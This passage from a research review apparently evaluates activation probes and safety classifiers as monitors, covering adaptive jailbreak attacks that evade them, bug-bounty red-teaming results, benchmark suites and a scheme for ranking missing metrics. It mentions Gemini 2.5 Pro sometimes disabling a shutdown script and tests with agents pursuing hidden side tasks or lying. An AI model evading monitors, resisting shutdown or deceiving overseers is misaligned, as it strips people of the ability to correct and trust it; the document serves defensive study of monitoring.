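The selected probe missed fewer attacks with known jailbreaks than without them, perhaps because the jailbreaks themselves look suspicious. Under adaptive red teaming, its miss rate was almost 18 times as high. The ranking of the monitors also changed, so a developer who relied on the static test would choose the selected probe, the worst of the three against an adaptive attacker. *Activation Monitoring* (2024) found activation monitors more robust than text classifiers at every level of attacker access, but the adaptive results for Gemini don't fit that pattern.

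The adaptive test also involved only limited adaptation. In the original version, a language model had up to ten turns to defeat the monitor and learned after each turn whether it had succeeded. Kramár and colleagues found that this worked no better than repeating the first turn independently, so the final test used a single attempt per request. AlphaEvolve had still improved the attacking model's instructions, raising its success rate from 20% to 26%. An attack counted as a success only if it passed the monitor and Gemini's reply was at least as harmful as the reply a version without safety training gave to the original request. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 431 attacks, which would give a 95% interval of 38 to 47% for the selected probe. People with more time and attempts could well do better than this attacker.

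Tests of models' own refusals show the same pattern. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports that fixed jailbreaks succeeded 12.2% of the time against OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and 73.5% of the time against Google's Gemma 4 E4B. An adaptive attacker, trained to succeed, did so 94% and 88% of the time, respectively. GPT-OSS-20B therefore looked about six times as safe as Gemma in the static test but had no advantage in the adaptive one. Models can still pass adaptive tests. After defensive training, the attacker's success rate against GPT-OSS-20B was 1%.

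A good result also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.72% against the newer Fable 5, but 8.19% after Fable 5's next minor update. Developers should therefore include an adaptive test in the checks they repeat after every update, even a minor one.

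### Anthropic's probe-based classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues tested Anthropic's probe alone and as part of a complete system. The test of the probe alone was static, using about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these testers had contributed to the training data. At a threshold that refused 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Because the testers had not been attacking this probe, the 1.4% should be compared with DeepMind's 2.41%. Anthropic has not published a figure comparable to the 42.46% for its probe alone.

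Paid testers looked for methods that would get the complete system to answer eight target questions about such weapons. The researchers counted a *high-risk vulnerability* when one method obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight. To count, an answer had to score at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
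|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without probes | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probes | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found their one high-risk vulnerability after 30 hours, and no method obtained sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. This robustness result is unusually complete because it covers the attackers' effort, the refusal rate on real traffic and the usefulness of the answers.

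The ranking of the systems is less certain than it appears in the table. If the final system and the previous generation had the same true rate, chance alone would produce a difference at least this favourable to the final system about 15% of the time. The protected models, the questions and the payments also varied between tests. A rate of vulnerabilities per million attempts is not comparable to a miss rate, since an attacker who finds one method can use it repeatedly and share it.

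Whether anyone finds a method that gets a system to answer every question also depends on who is looking. Paid testers found no such method for the two-stage cascade either, but experts outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools. A developer who reports that nobody broke a system should state who tried, for how long and with what tools.

### What layers can and cannot make up for

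DeepMind's probe missed two-fifths of adaptive attacks, yet DeepMind and Anthropic both recommend probes as part of a larger defence. They argue that no single layer has to be very robust if an attacker must defeat several at once. Anthropic's results give this some support. On jailbreak attempts, its probe's scores were less correlated with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than either did alone.

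How much a developer can relax the requirements for each layer depends on how they connect the layers. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of attacks and flag 1% of harmless exchanges. Suppose also that their errors are independent, which is optimistic for monitors with similar training data.

| Rule for the final alert | Attacks missed | Harmless exchanges flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Either monitor flags the exchange | 4% | 1.99% |
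| Both monitors flag the exchange | 36% | 0.01% |

An attacker has to defeat both monitors if either one can block an exchange alone, but only one if both must flag it. Anthropic's cascade resembles the second rule because its probe can only escalate exchanges, not refuse them. The company compensates by setting the probe's threshold low, so that it escalates about 5.5% of traffic, or roughly 110 exchanges for each one the system refuses. The probe can therefore raise many false alarms, but it still has to catch nearly every attack.

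A probe can need less recall when other safeguards supplement the monitor. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and suggest combining them with measures aimed at users, such as action against accounts. A monitor is more useful for identifying those accounts than its miss rate suggests, because an attacker who experiments on the live service triggers repeated alerts. If a probe misses 42.46% of adapted requests and the misses are independent, a user who sends ten of them has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of raising no alert.

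That protection comes too late if the first successful request does the damage, and it does not help if the attacker can practise elsewhere, for example on a stand-in for the monitor. A developer who relies on account-level action should therefore also test the system against attackers who prepare in private and arrive with a method that already works.

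## What current benchmark suites measure and leave out

Testing a monitor's concept, coverage, calibration and robustness from scratch takes a lot of labelled data and many hours of work by skilled attackers. A developer would prefer to use published benchmark suites, which are fixed sets of tasks, data and scores for comparing tools. Several suites cover interpretability tools, but few of their scores can be read as a miss rate or a false alarm rate.

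### Suites for sparse autoencoders

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) scores more than 200 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of seven designs, trained on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M, on eight metrics. Some metrics test how faithfully an SAE reconstructs activations and whether a language model can use a feature's label to predict when the feature will be active. Others test whether a few features are enough to classify texts and whether changing the features for one concept affects other concepts. The suite is for measuring progress in SAE training and choosing an SAE for a particular task.

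The Matryoshka SAE learns nested dictionaries so that general and specific concepts can both have features. At the usual levels of sparsity, it had the best scores on five of the eight metrics, although it reconstructed activations slightly less accurately than some alternatives.

Two of those five now look unreliable. *Spurious correlation removal* starts with a classifier trained on biased data in which, for example, every doctor is a man. The tester removes the SAE features most associated with gender and measures how much the classifier improves at recognising professions. *Targeted probe perturbation* removes the features that matter most to the probe for one concept and checks whether the probes for related concepts still work. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that both scores could fall during an SAE's training, which would mean that training makes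 SAEs worse. In a test on artificial activations with known features, a perfect SAE built from those features scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

Chanin recommends avoiding both metrics. The most reliable metric he tested uses small probes trained on SAE features for 113 classification datasets, and its score varied by only about 0.2% when he repeated the test on the same SAE. But this kind of metric doesn't distinguish well between good SAEs. On the artificial data, probes using 16 features were more than 99% accurate for almost every trained SAE, although the average similarity between learned and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

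Klotz and colleagues use a stricter test of meaning to evaluate SAEs trained on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. They match each human-labelled concept to a set of features, then test the match with pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird whose belly changes from plain to striped. The features for the new attribute should switch on, and those for the old one should switch off.

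Larger dictionaries offer more chances of an accidental match, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE with random weights. In their checks, only the two new scores reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones, and they propose these scores as the default way to evaluate SAEs. The same design could work for a text monitor, using pairs of requests that differ only in the harmful part, but the published scores are for images and don't cover harms.

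### Suites for detecting and changing concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the closest of the older suites to a test of monitors, because half of it measures concept detection. It uses texts that GPT-4o mini wrote to express 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. Each concept has 144 labelled training texts and about 72 test texts. The other half of the suite measures *steering*, which means changing activations to make the model express a concept. A language model scores the steered replies from 0 to 2 for fluency, relevance and presence of the concept, and the three scores combine into one. The researchers wanted to know whether steering could compete with prompting and fine-tuning as a way to control models.

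| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Classifier that counts words | 0.914 | Not tested |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

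The two SAE rows differ in how the feature was chosen. Picking the feature that best separated the training examples, instead of the one whose label named the concept, raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. A monitor built by searching a list of feature labels would probably score closer to 0.695.

The word-counting classifier did nearly as well as the probes, partly because GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negative ones. A classifier could therefore score well by recognising which model had written a text. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that counting words exploits statistical biases in generated text. Their test set partly corrects for this with hard negatives, in which GPT-4o mini uses a related word in a different sense. A classifier that recognised only GPT-4o mini's style would get those wrong.

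Wu and colleagues also tested detection when positives were rare by adding 3,600 negative texts, so that about 1% of the examples were positive. They reported F1, which combines precision and recall, at the threshold that maximized it. Suppose a detector catches 29 of 36 positive texts and raises 7 false alarms on 3,636 negative ones. Its F1 is 0.81, but its false alarm rate of 0.19% is about twice the invented service's limit, and its precision on that service would be only 4%.

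*Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes AxBench's result on steering, arguing that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. The dispute matters little for monitors, which don't need to change the model's behaviour.

Other suites test concepts by intervening on them. *RAVEL* (2024) tests whether a method can change one fact that a model associates with a city without changing the others. For example, if a researcher copies the features for "country" from Tokyo to Paris, the model should place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. The benchmark compared five families of methods on Llama 2 7B, and the best was a version of distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses labelled examples to learn the directions that carry a concept. Newer suites now include the task, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

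The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is designed to test whether new methods are real improvements. It uses four tasks, including two-digit arithmetic and multiple-choice science questions, on models with up to 8 billion parameters. Its first track scores methods for finding *circuits*, the parts of a model that carry out a task. A good circuit behaves like the whole model when the tester replaces the activity of everything outside it. On sentences that require the model to pick the right person's name, the best methods scored 0.03 to 0.04 for Gemma, where 0 means the circuit matches the full model's behaviour perfectly, while random circuits scored 0.69.

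The second track tests whether particular features carry a concept. For example, a tester gives the model 17 + 25 but replaces its "carry the one" features with those from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If the features represent the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such interventions that produce the predicted answer. For the position of the correct option in multiple-choice questions, the average score across Gemma 2 2B's layers was 77% with DAS, 63% with selected neurons and 51% with SAE features. No method found a convincing carry feature in Gemma. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) later reported substantial gains from non-linear methods on this track.

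MIB provides stronger evidence about mechanism than any detection score, but its setup is far from that of monitoring. Its second track drops every example that the model gets wrong. That makes sense for studying how a model performs a task, but a monitor has to work when the model misbehaves or fails.

### Suites for assessing a model

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a tool can predict if a model that has solved an olympiad mathematics problem will also solve most variants of it. A variant might change the side lengths of a triangle. The tool makes its prediction from the original problem and the model's internal activity. These predictions are meant to help people choose and audit models that have similar benchmark scores but may differ in reliability.

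The planned test set pairs 30 unpublished problems with at least eight leading models, for about 240 cases, and the main metric is accuracy. In the organisers' trials on an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's internal confidence was right 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Both figures varied widely between subsets of the data. The organisers expect the model's outward behaviour on the original problem to be insufficient in most cases, but they describe this as an assumption, which could be tested with a baseline that reads only the model's written solution.

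Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested natural language autoencoders on a more practical auditing benchmark, in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. This benchmark suits tools meant to give investigators leads, but a good result also depends on the agent using the tool and may not carry over to another agent. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite a different study in which tools that read a model's internals failed to help an auditing agent.

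### Tests designed for monitors

Newer work tests how well activation monitors detect what they are meant to catch. Liars' Bench, from 2025, collects lies and honest answers from open-weight models so that researchers can compare lie detectors. Hollinsworth and colleagues built a larger training collection, FIBS, and tested their probes on simulated agents, some with a hidden side task. The tests include 700 runs in one set of environments and 3,140 in another, with models as large as Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. The researchers want developers to use such probes to monitor risky models in deployment.

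Their results show that a summary score can obscure differences large enough to affect a deployment decision. In both sets of environments, the best probe's AUROC was no more than one percentage point above that of the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. But at a 1% false alarm rate on the largest Qwen model, the share of steps flagged after the agent had begun its side task was 25 to 28 percentage points higher for the best probe than for a monitor built on Kimi K3.

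Two details make the recall figures less useful for planning. The researchers set each threshold on the test data, so a developer who fixes one in advance may get a different false alarm rate. They also counted steps instead of complete runs, which matters because false alarms add up over a long run. The providers of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol also blocked many of the monitoring requests, so the comparison may not show what the strongest text monitors can do.

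*Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets out eleven tests for safety probes and applies them to four families of open models. It treats recognising a harmful request and predicting a harmful reply as separate tasks. When a user asked for a graphic depiction of domestic violence and Llama 3.1 8B refused, a probe for harmful requests correctly gave a high score of 0.998, and a probe for unsafe replies correctly gave a low score of 0.069. Testing a probe only on harmful requests therefore would not show a developer how well it can count harmful replies.

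How useful a probe appeared also depended on what it was compared with. In one scenario, probes scored 0.385 higher in AUROC than a simple search for refusal phrases. Compared with the best language-model judge, they scored 0.018 higher at recognising harmful requests and 0.010 lower at predicting harmful replies. In another scenario, reply length alone gave an AUROC of 0.995 on Llama, so a high probe score there would not show that the probe had detected the intended concept.

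Some prompts in the original test data contained item numbers that correlated with the labels, and the same requests appeared in both the training and test sets. Li, Yang and colleagues corrected these faults and trained new probes to predict unsafe replies from the prompt alone. The AUROC was 0.983 on Llama and between 0.889 and 0.938 on the other three models. Among harmful requests only, the Llama probe reached 0.973, so it was not just recognising harmful subjects. Other models labelled the replies, so any errors those models share would affect the results.

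Gao's audit comes closest to testing the decision to raise an alert. It covers four settings and counts false alarms per task, with thresholds fixed before the test. It sets separate standards for showing that activations carry a signal, that they improve on the visible text, and that the alarm itself works within a stated false alarm limit. None of the four settings met the last standard. In a test of web agents, the probe's AUROC was 0.874, but only 23 independent harmless cases were available for setting the threshold. Even a 10% false alarm limit with 95% confidence requires 29, so the procedure did not set a threshold.

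Collections of existing datasets are easier to assemble and can show whether a monitor works on data from a new source. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) uses 13 public datasets, nine of which contain malicious prompts, and leaves each dataset out of training in turn. The four datasets without malicious prompts provide about 7,000 harmless prompts, enough to roughly estimate a false alarm rate near 0.1%. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) uses the same method for attacks on language models. Probes on raw activations had an AUROC of 0.912 on unseen datasets, compared with 0.838 for probes on SAE features.

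### The suites against the needs of a monitor

In the next table, "partly" means a suite measures something related but leaves out a condition a developer would need, such as a threshold fixed in advance. The auditing benchmark isn't in the table because it scores whole investigations, and most of the columns don't apply to those.

| Suite or study | Recall at a low false alarm rate | Concept checks | Coverage | Calibration | Performance under shift | Detection of shift | Adversarial robustness | Comparison with text-only monitors |
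|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench | Absent | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| AxBench | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Measured |
| MIB and RAVEL | Absent | Measured | Absent | Absent | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Klotz and colleagues | Absent | Measured | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
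| AIMO Interpretability Challenge | Absent | Absent | Partly | Absent | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Partly | Measured | Partly | Absent | Measured | Absent | Absent | Measured |
| Li, Yang and colleagues | Absent | Measured | Partly | Absent | Measured | Absent | Partly | Measured |
| Gao | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Measured | Absent | Absent | Measured |

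No entry in the first column is marked "measured". AxBench reports F1 instead of recall at a stated false alarm rate, and Hollinsworth and colleagues chose their thresholds on the test data. Gao set thresholds beforehand, but used false alarm limits of 5% and 10%, which are 55 and 110 times the limit calculated for the invented service.

SAEBench is rated "partly" for concept checks because its spurious correlation removal metric is meant to test whether features separate a concept from others that usually occur with it, but the audit cast doubt on the score. SAEBench's absorption metric counts toward coverage because it finds cases where a feature should have activated but didn't, although only for the first letters of words. AxBench covers hundreds of concepts, but they come from lists of SAE feature labels, and Wu and colleagues note that these labels often describe particular words instead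 of abstract ideas.

The AIMO entry for shift is debatable. The whole challenge is about changes in the data, but the mathematical model, not the tool, has to handle them. The tool is tested less severely, on new problems with types of model that participants have already seen. The challenge is also marked "absent" for adversarial robustness because nobody alters a problem to mislead the tool.

The work by Li, Yang and colleagues partly covers adversarial robustness. They changed activations directly and reversed the probes' rankings in all ten cases they tested. This is a useful warning, but a user of a deployed model can change only the text, and some activation changes may be impossible to produce that way. The SAE robustness framework described in the previous section does start from the text, but it has no alert threshold.

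Under calibration, every entry except Gao's is "absent". The audit checks whether a threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms does so on new data, which matters for planning. It doesn't check whether 9% of the exchanges that score 0.09 are harmful.

The empty column for shift detection is surprising because the measurement is quite simple. A tester changes the data at a known moment and records whether and how soon an alarm goes off. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) does this for classifiers that read text. In one set of tests, its system detected 17 of 20 shifts, after an average of 32.6 steps. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 64 to 95%.

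The same work shows why such a test should include attacks. Text designed to fool one classifier scored about 0.01, much like safe traffic, so a check on that classifier's scores could not detect the attack. The same text raised a second classifier's average score from 0.05 to 0.78. A developer could adapt this comparison to a probe and a text monitor by watching for exchanges on which they suddenly disagree, though the evidence comes from only 22 successful attacks.

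Google DeepMind's tests of its Gemini probes fill several of the gaps, since they report errors by context and include an adaptive attack. But they cover only one kind of misuse, and outsiders can't run their own probes on Gemini's activations.

### Why the gaps exist

Most of the older suites answer scientific questions. Mueller and colleagues wanted to know whether a method had located a mechanism, and a false alarm rate would not have helped them. Karvonen and colleagues wanted researchers to get results quickly, so they required every evaluation to run automatically and finish within one to two hours per SAE, which rules out the human red teaming a robustness test needs.

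Labelled examples of real harm are also scarce. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only concepts with reliable labels, a small share of those a model represents. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that models rarely deceive anyone spontaneously, so they used instructions, pressure and role-play to produce lies, and they describe the resulting dataset as largely artificial. Gao had planned to require at least 40 positive cases for a test of agents under attack, but only 38 were available. This shortage partly explains the gaps in the table, because measuring recall takes dozens of cases for each harm in each context.

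Harmless examples are easier to collect than harmful ones, but a suite needs thousands of them to measure a low false alarm rate. AxBench's balanced test sets contain about 36 negative texts per concept, so a single false alarm raises the measured rate by nearly 3 percentage points. A suite that spreads its examples over 500 concepts can compare methods well on average but still be unable to measure the errors of any one detector.

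Access is the other obstacle. Reading activations requires the model's weights or the developer's cooperation, and the strongest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are closed. The older suites therefore use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, often chosen because someone had already published SAEs for them. Large open-weight models have narrowed the difference in scale, as the tests on Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3 show. But a probe's error rates depend on the model it reads, so even a perfect public suite could not establish those rates for a closed model. The developer would have to run the tests and let someone else check the results.

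### Does a high rank predict a good monitor?

A benchmark need not serve every use. Karvonen and colleagues decline to combine their eight metrics into one score because users have different priorities and any weighting would be arbitrary. MIB's interventions are the right test for a claim about mechanism, and adding a false alarm rate would not improve that test. However, a developer can cite a high rank on one of these suites as evidence that a monitor works only if the rank predicts performance in monitoring.

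None of these studies ranks tools on a benchmark suite and then measures the same tools as deployed monitors, so the evidence that rankings predict performance in deployment is indirect. It best supports using benchmarks to choose between broad kinds of tool. In AxBench, probes trained on labelled examples beat even the best-chosen SAE features, and *When Benchmarks Lie* found the same order on unseen attack datasets. A developer who used AxBench to decide between a probe and a single SAE feature would probably have chosen well.

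The ranks are much less informative when the SAEs are similar. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE three times each, and on several metrics a different variant came first in each round. The metrics' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 when he compared very different SAEs, but only 0.08, or almost no agreement, when he compared similar ones. A new design that comes first on SAEBench by a small margin may have done so because of its random seed.

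Success at one task is also a poor guide to success at another. AxBench tested nine methods on both detection and steering, and the correlation between their ranks on the two tasks was only 0.33, which could easily be chance with so few methods. The linear probe ranked second at detection but eighth at steering, so someone who chose a monitor by its steering performance would have rejected one of the best detectors.

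Even a ranking by detection performance, such as AUROC, can mislead an operator who has to set a threshold. Gao's combined monitors, which used both activations and visible text, had an AUROC of 0.957 for recognising high-stakes conversations and 0.935 for predicting refusals. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the high-stakes monitor caught 64.2% of its cases and the refusal monitor caught 71.9%. The tasks differ, so these figures don't show which monitor is better, but they do show that a monitor with a higher AUROC can have lower recall at a given false-alarm rate. In an exploratory comparison, Gao also found a change that lowered a monitor's AUROC but made it more useful at a 10% false-alarm limit.

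Benchmark results for a monitor can also stop holding after the model is updated. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) proposes a benchmark for monitors that become unreliable when the model changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes a test in which a probe still ranked examples in the same order after an update, but a threshold set for 5% false alarms no longer gave that rate. A suite that reported only AUROC would have recorded no change, even though the operator could have received far more or far fewer alerts to review.

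A developer can use current benchmark suites to shortlist tools and find known weaknesses, such as feature absorption or reliance on vocabulary. To choose between two good probes, the developer has to compare their recall at the intended threshold, on the model and traffic the probes will monitor.

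## Deciding which missing metrics to build first

Published suites mostly leave out recall at a low false alarm rate, calibration, detection of distribution shift and adversarial robustness. A developer who needs these measurements has to build them, and can rarely do so all at once. The order matters because if a monitor fails an early test, the developer may never need to build the later ones.

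### A rule for ranking

For each missing metric, the developer estimates the chance *P* that its result would change the decision to rely on the tool, the harm *H* avoided if it did, and the cost *C* of measuring it well. Then

priority = *P* × *H* / *C*.

The product *P* × *H* is a rough version of what decision theorists call the value of information. Estimates of the work needed to build a metric should include collecting and labelling examples, which often takes longer than running the test.

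Developers can easily set *P* too high for a metric that is merely interesting. They can guard against this by writing down, before the test, which results would lead them to reject, restrict or rebuild the monitor. If they can't name any, *P* is zero. For a monitor that already has an AUROC of 0.99 on balanced data, a second balanced test has a *P* close to zero. Adaptive red teaming should have a much higher *P*, since it reversed the ranking of Google DeepMind's monitors.

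The decision may involve more than a yes or no. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from the evaluator METR, suggests using measurements of monitors to decide how much monitoring a powerful agent needs, and what kind. If a result leads to twice as many reviewers, that also counts as a changed decision.

### The ranking for two uses

Suppose the invented service needs five metrics for a monitor that selects exchanges for review. *H* is the number of additional harmful exchanges the service would catch each day if a bad result led the developer to repair the monitor, and *C* is measured in person-weeks. The operator also wants to claim that nobody obtained usable help with a biological weapon from the service last year. For that use, *H* is a score from 0 to 100, where 100 is the harm of relying completely on a false claim. The two scales can differ because the developer compares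 priorities only within one use.

All the numbers are guesses made up for illustration. Each cell gives *P* × *H* / *C*, the priority and the rank.

| Missing metric | Selecting exchanges for review | Supporting a claim of absence |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at the intended threshold | 0.4 × 20 / 4 = 2.0 (1st) | 0.2 × 30 / 10 = 0.6 (4th) |
| Calibration of high scores | 0.3 × 4 / 1 = 1.2 (2nd) | 0.05 × 5 / 1 = 0.25 (5th) |
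| Coverage of harms and contexts | 0.5 × 15 / 10 = 0.75 (3rd) | 0.6 × 80 / 20 = 2.4 (1st) |
| Detection of shift | 0.2 × 10 / 4 = 0.5 (4th) | 0.3 × 50 / 10 = 1.5 (3rd) |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.4 × 20 / 40 = 0.2 (5th) | 0.7 × 100 / 40 = 1.75 (2nd) |

Calibration comes second for the review queue because the reviewers' verdicts already supply the labels, so measuring it takes little extra work. It comes last for the claim of absence because that claim depends on exchanges that raised no alert. Overall recall also drops, from first to fourth, on the assumption that nobody would consider such a claim unless the monitor's average recall already looked excellent. The danger then is that the average hides a gap in what the monitor catches, or that an attacker has found such a gap.

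Some metrics take more work for the claim of absence because the standard is stricter. Showing that recall is at least 99% takes about ten times as many harmful cases as showing that it is at least 90%. The 40 weeks for robustness are close to the roughly 43 working weeks (1,736 hours) that Anthropic's paid testers spent on its final classifier system.

A developer can postpone a low-ranked test but not skip it. The first three tests for the claim of absence take 70 person-weeks in total. A developer with only 20 person-weeks can fill in the coverage table, but should then narrow the claim or drop it.

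### How far to trust the order

Halving or doubling any one priority changes some neighbouring ranks but not the broad pattern. For the review queue, robustness stays last and recall in the top two. For the claim of absence, coverage, robustness and shift detection stay in the top three in some order, and calibration stays last.

Guesses can be wrong in several places at once, though. Suppose every estimate of *P*, *H* and *C* is independently off by a factor of two, taken as one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale. If the calculated priorities of two metrics are *A* and *B*, the chance that the first truly outranks the second is

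Φ(ln(*A*/*B*) / (√6 × ln 2)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. (The formula ignores the fact that probabilities can't exceed 1.) For the review queue, recall has a 91% chance of truly outranking robustness, but only a 62% chance of outranking calibration. For the claim of absence, coverage's lead over robustness is barely better than a coin toss, at 57%. A developer shouldn't spend long arguing over priorities that are within a factor of two of each other, and can choose between them by convenience.

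A change in the amount of work a test takes could matter more than all this uncertainty. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met its goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants together. It compared the automated system with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers. If a similar system, once built, cut the work for a robustness test from 40 weeks to eight, robustness would rise to third place for the review queue, with a priority of 1.0, and to a clear first for the claim of absence, with 8.75.

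### What researchers would measure first

Li and colleagues, whose attacks altered SAE features by changing one token, argue that robustness must be a fundamental consideration for any concept representation. One reason they give is that most SAE evaluations assume the person who supplies an explanation and the person who relies on it want the same thing. But an attacker, such as a user who wants malware, has a strong incentive to make the activations look innocent.

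Their other reason applies even without an attacker. If a slight change in wording makes a text activate the features of an unrelated one, nobody can give those features precise labels, so a robustness test also tests whether the labels are right. This is a good argument for testing robustness early, even when the tool only gives investigators leads. But a developer can do much of that testing with paraphrases and small edits, which take a tiny fraction of the effort of 40 weeks of red teaming. Someone who accepts the argument can still leave the adaptive test for a review queue until last.

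Robustness would be more beneficial if developers used detectors in training. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, an article from FAR.AI, argues that detectors that withstand adversarial pressure could help produce aligned models as well as catch misaligned ones. Training would reward the model for low detector scores, which would put the detector under the strongest pressure, so adaptive testing would have to come first.

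Google DeepMind's interpretability team judges progress by practical tasks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing a *proxy task*, an objective test on today's models that stands in for the real goal. They would keep a proxy task only if success on it would make them believe they were closer to that goal.

The team learned this from its own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. It improved how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity, but nobody knew how low the error needed to be, or what a lower error implied about the uses of an SAE. In terms of the ranking, *P* was close to zero. Practical tests were far more informative. For example, the team had predicted that probes on SAE features would generalise better to unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

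The same post recommends trying simple methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. They then stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, and the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations. A developer should give a text-only monitor the same test as the probe, because a tie between them is one of the results most likely to change the decision. As models write out less of their reasoning, developers will need to repeat that comparison for each new model.

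Improving a metric can require understanding the model. Nanda and colleagues point to an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal and others, who had not been told the goal, tried to discover it. Success can be scored, but it is hard to achieve without understanding something about the model. Critics still worry that this approach gives up on understanding, and the blogger yogesh argues in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that researchers must commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric. This objection is stronger when a metric is the only evidence that something is absent, since a good score on known cases doesn't explain why the monitor would catch an unknown one.

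Lindsey, at Anthropic, considers the evaluation of activation monitors increasingly urgent and writes that the team now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. On that schedule, a simple test of recall on current traffic is more useful than an elaborate benchmark that will not be ready for two years. Nanda and colleagues report that Lindsey is more cautious than the DeepMind team about objective tasks, which he finds useful for final validation but not particularly helpful during research. This difference matters little when deciding whether to deploy a finished monitor, because that decision requires final validation.

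An operator who uses a monitor to block or review exchanges should measure its error rates first. Oxford researchers Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, describe an urgent need for better tools to evaluate the safety of advanced AI. A survey that followed in November, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), proposes a common framework for evaluating claims about a model's mechanisms. The University of Oxford's *Survey explores how understanding AI could help make it safer* summarises the framework's five areas: how accurately an explanation identifies the processes behind a behaviour, how completely it explains them, whether the findings stay consistent, whether tests can verify them, and how easily people can understand them. These are sensible standards for an investigator's explanation, but a monitor could do well on all five and still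 raise 10,000 false alarms a day.

### Test data before metrics

The ranking lists each metric separately, but most of them depend on the same labelled examples. Recall, coverage and the miss rate under attack all require examples that people have confidently labelled as harmful. Calibration before launch requires them too, because reviewers have not yet confirmed any alerts. A shift detector can run without labels, but teams need labelled cases to find out whether an alarm matters.

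Suppose three of the four weeks for the review queue's recall test go into collecting harmful examples, and the coverage table can use the same examples. Once the developer has them, the table takes seven weeks instead of ten, and its priority rises from 0.75 to 1.07. If ten developers share the work of collecting the examples equally, the recall test takes each of them 1.3 weeks, and its priority rises from 2.0 to 6.2. Shared test data may therefore be the best thing to build first, even though it isn't itself a metric. Nanda and colleagues also want researchers to build datasets and infrastructure that speed up later work on practical tasks.

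The examples have to be reliably labeled as well as numerous. *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), a collection of agent runs from METR, includes 8,229 that METR believes are benign but has not thoroughly checked. METR estimates that 6% of these labels are wrong, and reports monitor results only on the runs it fully reviewed. It was right to be careful, because when a monitor's false alarm rate is low, even a much smaller share of mislabeled runs can outnumber the real false alarms.

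AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that one text-reading monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful synthetic attacks, depending on how the testers generated them. A shared collection of examples should therefore draw on several generation methods and record which one produced each case.

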